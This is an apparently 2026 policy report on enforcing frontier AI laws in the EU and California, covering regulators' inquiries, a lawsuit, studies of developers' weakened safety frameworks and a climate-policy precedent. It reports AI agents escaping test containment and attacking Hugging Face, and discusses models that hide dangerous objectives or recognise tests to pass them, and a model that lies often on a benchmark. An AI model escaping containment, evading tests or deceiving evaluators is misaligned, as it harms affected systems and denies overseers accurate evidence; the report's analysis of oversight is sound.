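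Accounts of the Commission's first formal step, a set of requests for information, differ slightly on its date and scope. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports an announcement on September 1, but the Commission had sent the requests a week earlier. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents developers before the AI Office, so he was well placed to know. His date also fits an interview published on August 26, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests had gone out that week.

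A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). But Euractiv connects that figure with questions about copyright and describes the safety questions separately. Both accounts can be right if about 30 companies received requests in total and most had to answer only about copyright and training data. Mätzler confirms that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, and Virkkunen added that not every developer had received the security questions. Fewer than 30 frontier developers therefore had to answer them, but the Commission has not published the exact number or named any of the companies.

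The safety questions covered three subjects. The first was how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or an AI system. This included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The second was how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. The third was how developers monitor the use of a model after its release.

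These three subjects are sensible ones to begin with because they depend on what a company does each day, which is hard to judge from a safety framework. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, called the related requests about training data "a necessary first step" and said that information requests alone were not enough to enforce the Act.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

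In October the AI Office turned to specific incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. That day Virkkunen held a special meeting with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. Panel members then contributed their own questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the EU AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, later confirmed that officials had asked the companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had since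 changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices.

Legally, an information request comes before any formal investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this one an investigation, which is fair in the everyday sense. The Commission had announced no conclusions about either company by early December.

Four months without a fine is also normal for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose main duties for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months and against several other platforms later, but it fined none of them in the first year. If the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic are poor, a better sign of how serious the Commission is will be whether it opens formal proceedings in the first half of 2027.

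### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The inquiry may run into a legal obstacle because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation". Its main concepts concern goods a company sells, and they fit badly with an unreleased model that has already reached real systems.

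The Commission's official position, as Soares reports it, is that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. But an official who spoke anonymously to Euronews was more cautious, and said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. The Act would become enforceable, however, if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

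Under the official position, the AI Office could act against a developer with an insecure test environment before anything escaped, but under the anonymous official's version it would have to wait for an escape that reached Europe. Two companies could then run equally careless tests, and only the one whose agents attacked a business with European customers would be held accountable.

The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and Article 52 usually requires developers to notify the Commission long before release. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not cover unreleased models at all. Scannell's reading is more convincing for a model that a company builds purely for research and never intends to sell.

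The Hugging Face case may not be a clear example of an unreleased model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption fits it poorly. OpenAI could reply that it was testing an experimental version with fewer safeguards, and the dispute would then be over when a modified model counts as a new one.

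Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies are following the Code of Practice. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Officials could ask whether the companies kept these promises before deciding whether the Act covered the July tests. They would still need to show a breach of the Act itself before imposing a fine.

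Pandit considers the power to restrict a model's sale one of the strongest in the Act, but he points out that a developer can respond that it has shut that model down and now uses another. He suggests that regulators spell out other measures, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Restricting access seems better suited to these incidents, in which the danger came from the test environment rather than the public version of a model.

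### An office of about 40 specialists

Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit just before enforcement began. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in the "AI safety unit", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two figures probably describe the same unit, so about 40 is a reasonable estimate.

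Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

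Forty people can read the developers' safety frameworks and model reports, because there are perhaps only a dozen companies. They would find it much harder to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did over several days, or to run their own tests of several new models at once. The office can draw on the scientific panel and on its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

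### What confidential dialogue hides

Since August 2025, the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not receive the August request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months.

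That makes the public record hard to interpret. The office may trust a developer that has received no formal request, or it may already be questioning that developer closely in private. If officials found that a risk tier in a company's safety framework was too vague to test and persuaded the company to rewrite it, the Act would have worked as intended, but nobody outside would know. Outsiders also wouldn't know if officials had noticed the vague tier and let it pass.

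Outsiders have few ways around this secrecy. The Act binds the Commission to confidentiality, as Orrick notes, and members of the scientific panel have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, but it will treat what it receives as confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Some of the secrecy is necessary, since the documents describe security weaknesses and an employee who reports a violation may need protection. The Commission would have less need to withhold the number of frontier developers it has questioned or the number of serious incidents they have reported.

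One episode suggests that the office's formal powers had some effect before it could use them. In the spring of 2026, giving the Commission access to new models was voluntary. OpenAI offered access to one, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesman said publicly that once the office's powers began in August, it would make sure it got access if it needed it. Anthropic had agreed by the start of June. It may well have agreed anyway, but both sides negotiated knowing that access would soon be compulsory.

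### California's suit against OpenAI

More is known about OpenAI's incidents from a California lawsuit than from the EU's inquiry. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the company in September, subpoenaed it on September 30, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous, but ran them in a flawed environment with their usual protections removed and overlooked signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure test environments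 and constant monitoring, and that it failed to follow its internal policies.

According to Xinhua, OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

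Bonta brought the case under two general laws, which appear in the caption of the complaint:

- The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

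The caption does not mention S.B. 53. The statute could still matter to the case, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law when it violates another statute. But Bonta requests penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, which are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled. A single violation of S.B. 53 can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

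Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger to the public and give up any profits it made from them. Getting this order, rather than money, is probably his main purpose. Such an order could regulate how OpenAI tests its models, which S.B. 53 leaves almost entirely to the developer. To get one, Bonta has to persuade a judge that unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance, an old legal idea better known from pollution cases.

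California had said that the Hugging Face attack fell below S.B. 53's threshold for reporting an incident, but neither of the older, general laws requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Congress is also less likely to override the older laws. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let states keep applying general laws that don't target AI developers, so a suit like this one could survive even if Congress overrode S.B. 53.

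The federal government has begun to use general law too. Bot Mutiny reports, citing Axios, that on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents. A legal nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

### The state frontier laws themselves

The suit shows that California is willing to take a frontier developer to court over safety, but it is weaker evidence that the state is enforcing S.B. 53. That law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Some of Bonta's allegations come close to violations, but a promise about secure testing may not be a statement about catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored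 may not have been part of its published framework.

A fine under S.B. 53 would soon become public, because the attorney general has to sue to obtain one. Incidents are much harder for the public to track, because individual reports are confidential and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until January 2027. That summary may still leave out most of OpenAI's 80 incidents, because the law rarely requires a developer to report an escape that injures nobody.

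New York has no frontier duties to enforce until January 1, 2027. Its main preparation is the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois will start requiring incident reports on the same day. Because both states copied California's definition of an incident, a repeat of the Hugging Face attack could fall outside all three laws.

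## Studies of whether developers changed their conduct

Enforcement has barely started, so the best evidence on whether developers follow the rules comes from studies of what the companies publish. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect risk management or harm. Later studies show that several large developers have written fuller safety frameworks while weakening some of their most important earlier promises. None of these studies establishes that the laws made developers' conduct safer.

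### The frameworks before California's law

Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025, just before S.B. 53 took effect, so their study provides a useful baseline. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who in the company is responsible for this.

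Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% just by copying the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. This is more informative than the low scores, which are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice.

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do, not safeguards. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

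These scores rate written promises, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful company with a vague one.

### Grades five months into the law

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
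| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Only Meta's overall grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. The summer edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, so some grades may have fallen without any change in how the companies handle frontier risks. A few indicators, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey, also have little to do with the law.

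When it graded the companies' frameworks, the institute found that five companies had published and updated fuller ones as American and European deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release, much the same gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company.

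Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice but has not published a framework. Signatories need not publish their frameworks in full, so this doesn't show a breach, but it means that studies of public documents can miss whatever effect the Code has.

The experts were most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. California's law allows developers to make such changes if they publish a justification.

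### What three companies rewrote

Zhu (2026) measured such changes in *Silent Revision* by comparing successive versions of the frameworks and tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions. The table shows three revisions made after S.B. 53 took effect. The figures for unchanged commitments are the total minus the changed ones.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Meta, 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
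| Commitments in the earlier version | 69 | 49 | 48 |
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 56 | 11 | 24 |
| Strengthened | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| Not materially changed | 9 | 25 | 14 |
| New commitments | 26 | 57 | 10 |

Anthropic's policy changed most. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet those requirements. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops that promise and a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It includes an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors, and provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports.

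Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change by saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Staff who know that a bad test result would halt the business have a reason to interpret it generously. This is a reasonable argument against thresholds that only one company observes, but it is also an argument for having someone outside the company interpret the results.

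Anthropic wrote a second document for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, describes it as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. In her account, the detailed promises are voluntary, while the legally binding ones are vague. Anthropic (2026) does call the Responsible Scaling Policy "the voluntary framework". However, Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document, so the division is not quite as clear as Gallagher describes.

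The compliance document also contains the clearest evidence of the law's influence. Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in almost the same words as the statute. But the company has removed the document's three earlier versions from the website that hosts it, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

Meta's revision is the most encouraging of the three. The company added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened. Since Meta refused to sign the EU Code, the state laws are a more likely legal cause than the Code. But Meta was also catching up with the leading developers at the time, and the Future of Life Institute's experts noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle.

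xAI made 44 material changes in June 2026 and, according to Zhu, published no account of them. If xAI counts as a large frontier developer, this looks like a breach of S.B. 53's duty to justify material modifications. The statute doesn't define "material", but weakening, removing or moving half of the earlier commitments would seem to qualify.

Across all twelve revisions, companies changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or moved 230 of them (75%). They also added 173 new commitments. If the additions count as changes too, those 230 make up slightly less than half of the total. Many frameworks therefore became both longer and less strict.

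Companies often did not explain clearly what they had changed. When they gave an explanation, they did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, or 30% if a vague reference to the subject counts as identifying a change. They were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. The share of changes left unclear was 60% in revisions from before January 2026 and 67% in later ones. There is no sign of improvement, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law made explanations less clear.

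Zhu therefore recommends that the law require companies to list every material change. S.B. 53 currently allows a company to give a general justification without identifying particular cuts. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did much of the classification, and no second person independently checked it.

### The problem of attribution

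Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so the existence of a framework is little evidence of the laws' effect. Twelve of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had published one by the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, and Zhu found the same number in September 2026. The laws therefore seem not to have led any more of these companies to publish, although some of the remaining companies may be too small for the state laws to cover.

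Some developers had changed their conduct before the laws applied. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those companies were following voluntary frameworks. Anthropic likewise says that much of its compliance framework reflects practices it has followed for years.

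The laws might still have kept developers from cutting back on existing practices. Without S.B. 53, a company under commercial pressure might have stopped publishing a framework. The studies can't detect such an effect because they have no comparison group of similar developers that the laws don't cover. Researchers could learn more from duties that companies did not already perform, such as sending California summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but those summaries are confidential.

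### Whether companies kept their promises

Gallagher describes two disputed releases from February 2026, after S.B. 53 made large developers' frameworks binding. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken California law.

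OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it made an important safeguard depend on an ability that it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

The second dispute concerns Google, which had promised new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. It updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said additional tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, it published a report on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects was already running Deep Think. If so, the public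 had used a new frontier model for seven days before Google published the report that California requires at release.

xAI's case is clearer, but it dates from 2025, before the law applied. The company had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the episode in the week that Newsom signed S.B. 53. It shows the value of a precise threshold, since outsiders could compare two numbers without seeing any internal documents.

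### What behavioural tests cannot prove

A developer that keeps all its promises may still be unable to show that its model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testers can observe only what a model does, while regulators increasingly want evidence about what it might be hiding. Testers see the same behaviour from a model that conceals a dangerous objective during a test as from a model that has none.

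Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes a certain test, while a model with one recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1), or about 9.1%, so the result barely changes the officials' estimate. If the test caught half of the models with hidden objectives, the chance after a pass would be about 5.3%. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes the 90% pass rate the more realistic case.

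Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are sufficient to show that a model has a capability, so the argument does not apply to every test. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in front of the testers, they know it has that ability.

The paper is less convincing about S.B. 53, which it classes among the rules that demand the most unverifiable claims. California requires a developer to describe and summarize its risk assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. A developer could comply by honestly reporting that its tests were inconclusive. The danger is that officials or the public will treat a summary of passed tests as proof of safety.

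Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internal workings as well. They cite experiments in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. These experiments required access to the model's weights and activity, which independent evaluators do not normally get. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

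*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defends disclosure by arguing that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a published framework creates a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim turns out to be false. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly defend S.B. 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports these arguments, since the Midas Project built its case by comparing OpenAI's framework with the company's report on the model. But a written record is much less useful when a model has a hidden objective, because there may be nothing to compare until the model causes harm.

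Outside evaluators have gained somewhat better access to companies' models. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of risks from internal use to cover several companies. California law does not require such access, so the companies' cooperation is better evidence of what they will do voluntarily than of the law's effect.

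### What compliance has cost

There is little evidence on cost. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that the companies S.B. 53 covers "are basically already doing these things", though they still faced awkward questions such as how to protect trade secrets. If she is right, the law adds little cost because companies already did most of what it requires, which also makes its effect hard to detect. The paper on internal deployments does not cover the time, staff and money that reporting would take, but suggests that companies could save effort by publishing redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they must already submit to the state.

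None of these studies counts delayed releases or features withheld from Europe, so they can't test Meta's prediction that the EU Code would slow AI progress there. The US federal government, not the European or state rules, caused the best-documented interruptions of 2026, which affected Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

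## The precedent of state climate policy

California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether state rules can outlast a hostile administration, but climate policy has a longer record. State climate rules that needed federal permission have fared badly since 2019. Those that relied on a state's own powers have survived federal attack better, although the states' own politicians have abandoned some of them. The frontier AI laws rely on the states' own powers, so the climate record is mildly encouraging.

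### How California got its own car standards

California began to control vehicle pollution about a decade before the federal government did. The first federal law on car emissions, passed in 1965, had no pre-emption clause. Carmakers then faced what an appeals court later called an "anarchic patchwork" of programmes, and in 1967 Congress barred the states from setting their own standards for new vehicles. California's members of Congress negotiated an exception, the waiver, which is now part of the Clean Air Act. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains the procedure:

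1. California adopts a standard and determines that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones.
2. It asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the federal ban. The EPA offers a public hearing and takes written comments.
3. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination is arbitrary, that the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they are inconsistent with the Act's requirements for federal standards.
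4. California can then enforce the standard.

Only California can apply for a federal waiver to set its own vehicle emission standards, because no other state had such standards before March 30, 1966. Other states may adopt California's standards without EPA approval if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40% of new car registrations.

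Supporters of the waiver also wanted California to try out controls for the rest of the country. In 1967, Senator George Murphy of California promised that his state would "act as a testing agent" (quoted in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Federal regulators borrowed most of their first emission standards from California.

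### Withdrawn in 2019, restored in 2022

The EPA went four decades without fully refusing a California waiver request. Its only full refusal came in 2008, when the state wanted to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and the Obama administration reversed it the next year. In 2013 the EPA granted another waiver, for a package of rules meant to cut carbon dioxide emissions from new cars by 34% between the 2016 and 2025 model years.

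In September 2019, during Trump's first term, the EPA withdrew the parts of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles. It had never withdrawn a waiver before. The Biden administration restored them in March 2022.

Five carmakers (Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen) made their own agreements with California to keep reducing emissions. They had already invested in cleaner vehicles, and demand for electric cars was growing. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into four of them, then closed it without taking action. General Motors and Toyota supported the federal government in court. California could not enforce its greenhouse gas standards during those years, but several large manufacturers still followed similar ones.

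### What Congress cancelled in 2025

The next attempt did more lasting damage because it went through Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new federal regulation with a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three of California's waivers as if they were regulations. The EPA had stated in the waivers that they were not, and the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. Senate Republicans voted to proceed anyway. Trump signed the three resolutions canceling the waivers on June 12, 2025.

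Once Congress has cancelled a regulation in this way, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a new law authorizes it. A future president therefore can't simply restore these waivers the way Biden's EPA did in 2022.

The best known of the cancelled standards would have raised the electric share of new cars sold in California from 35% in 2026 to 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The other two covered trucks and heavy-duty engines. The National Law Review describes the uncertainty facing manufacturers that had been preparing to meet the standards from the 2026 model year.

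This time the industry gave California less support. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief from the state's rules. In August 2025 four truck makers, including Daimler, sued California to escape its standards and an agreement they had signed with the state two years earlier. Companies can evidently lose interest in keeping a voluntary agreement with a state once the rule behind it is gone.

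California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. They argued that the EPA's relabelling of the waivers was a pretext and that the resolutions violated the separation of powers (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). In February 2026 the judge said that some of the claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court decision (Law360, *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*). The case was still pending in November. Even if the states win, their standards will have gone without a federal waiver for well over a year.

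### The fight over older waivers

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and in July it sent another two. California sued again. Repeal would have barred the state indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026).

On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell blocked the referral of the first four. The EPA had told Congress that the waivers were rules, but argued in court that it might only have sent a report, without reclassifying anything. Howell said the agency was asking her to engage in "Orwellian doublethink". The fuel industry had changed its position too. In 2009 its trade groups relied on the EPA's view that a waiver was not a rule, but by 2021 one of them was arguing the opposite.

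The administration appealed within two weeks (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*, 2026). Senior Senate Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn Howell's ruling, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote under the fast procedure (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026). With Democrats in control of Congress from January 2027, repeal is unlikely for the next two years even if the administration wins its appeal.

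### Carbon markets that needed no waiver

California also limits greenhouse gases through a carbon market. The state caps total emissions and issues a matching number of permits, which companies can trade. In 2013 it agreed to link this market with Quebec's.

The Trump administration sued in October 2019, claiming that California was conducting its own foreign policy. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California* records how each of the four claims failed:

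- In March 2020 the court held that the agreement was too minor to count as a treaty, which states may not make.
- It also held that the agreement was not a compact, which would have needed the consent of Congress. Among other reasons, either side could change or leave it on its own.
- In July the court rejected the claim that the market intruded on foreign affairs. The government had not identified "a clear and express foreign policy that directly conflicts" with it.
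- The government itself abandoned the remaining claim, about foreign commerce.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Legal Attack Fails on California-Quebec Climate Pact* (2020) notes that a federal victory could have led to further challenges. The Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021, so no higher court ruled on the pact. Trump criticized the carbon market in an executive order in April 2025, and California extended it to 2045 that September.

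This case matters for AI because the Justice Department might argue that the frontier laws interfere with national security or with American policy towards China. The Quebec ruling came from a district court and does not bind other judges, but if they followed it, the department would have to identify a definite federal policy that the state law contradicts. General statements about winning an AI race would probably not be enough.

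The clearest estimate of what state climate policy has achieved comes from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a similar market for power plants in north-eastern states that began in 2009. In *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?* (2015), Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff estimated that emissions in the region would have been 24% higher without the programme. They attributed about half of the region's decline to it, after allowing for the recession and cheap natural gas. Harrison Fell and Maniloff later found that some electricity generation had moved to gas plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio, which were outside the market, so the net benefit was smaller.

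Virginia joined RGGI in 2021. Its Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, took the state out at the end of 2023 by having a state board repeal the regulation. A Virginia judge ruled the next year that only the legislature could withdraw the state, but the state appealed and stayed out. On June 30, 2026, Youngkin's Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, signed a law to rejoin (ARLnow, *Governor Spanberger Signs Legislation to Address High Energy Costs & Rejoin RGGI*, 2026), and membership resumed the next day (Graham, *Virginia formally back in Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, 2026). The state now plans to pass some of its RGGI revenue on to electricity customers (Hafner, *Virginia is back in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, 2026), which may make a future exit less popular.

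Virginia left the carbon market by its own decision, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor gave up on joining it in a November 2025 budget deal. The federal government forced neither state's decision. Federal pre-emption is therefore only one threat to the frontier AI laws, because states can also weaken their own laws. California's legislature, for example, could trade away part of S.B. 53 in a negotiation over something else.

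| State policy | Federal permission needed? | Federal action | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's 2013 car standards | Yes | EPA withdrew part of the waiver in 2019 | Waiver restored in 2022; a court has blocked its referral to Congress |
| California's electric car and truck standards | Yes | Congress cancelled the waivers in 2025 | No waiver; the states' lawsuit is pending |
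| California's carbon market with Quebec | No | Justice Department sued in 2019 and lost | Extended to 2045 |
| Virginia's membership of RGGI | No | None | Left in 2023, rejoined in 2026 |

### The 2025 lawsuits against the states

In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to identify state climate laws that burdened American energy production and to stop their enforcement where they were unlawful. The December order on state AI laws takes much the same approach but adds a task force.

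The Justice Department sued four states within weeks of the climate order. Two of them, New York and Vermont, had passed "climate superfund" laws, which charge fossil fuel companies for damage linked to their past emissions. New York's law would collect $75 billion over 25 years. The other two, Hawaii and Michigan, had no such law but were planning to sue oil companies, and the department tried to block those suits before they were filed. Hawaii filed its suit the next day.

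The Justice Department filed its climate lawsuits three weeks after Trump's order on state climate policy. After the AI order, it waited more than four months to join its first case, which xAI had brought. Part of the reason may be that in the climate suits the government could argue that an existing statute, the Clean Air Act, preempted the state measures. It has no comparable statute to cite against S.B. 53.

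### Where the comparison with AI holds

Several writers treat the Clean Air Act as a model for AI policy. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, proposes federal minimum standards that states could exceed, and criticizes the 2025 AI moratorium for offering states no waiver process. The Center for American Progress (2025) also cites the Act as an example of a federal baseline that allows stronger state protections.

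The Clean Air Act treats cars differently from factories and power plants. Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but let California keep some of that power under conditions that a federal agency applies. State frontier AI laws are in roughly the same position as California's car standards before 1967, with no federal statute displacing them.

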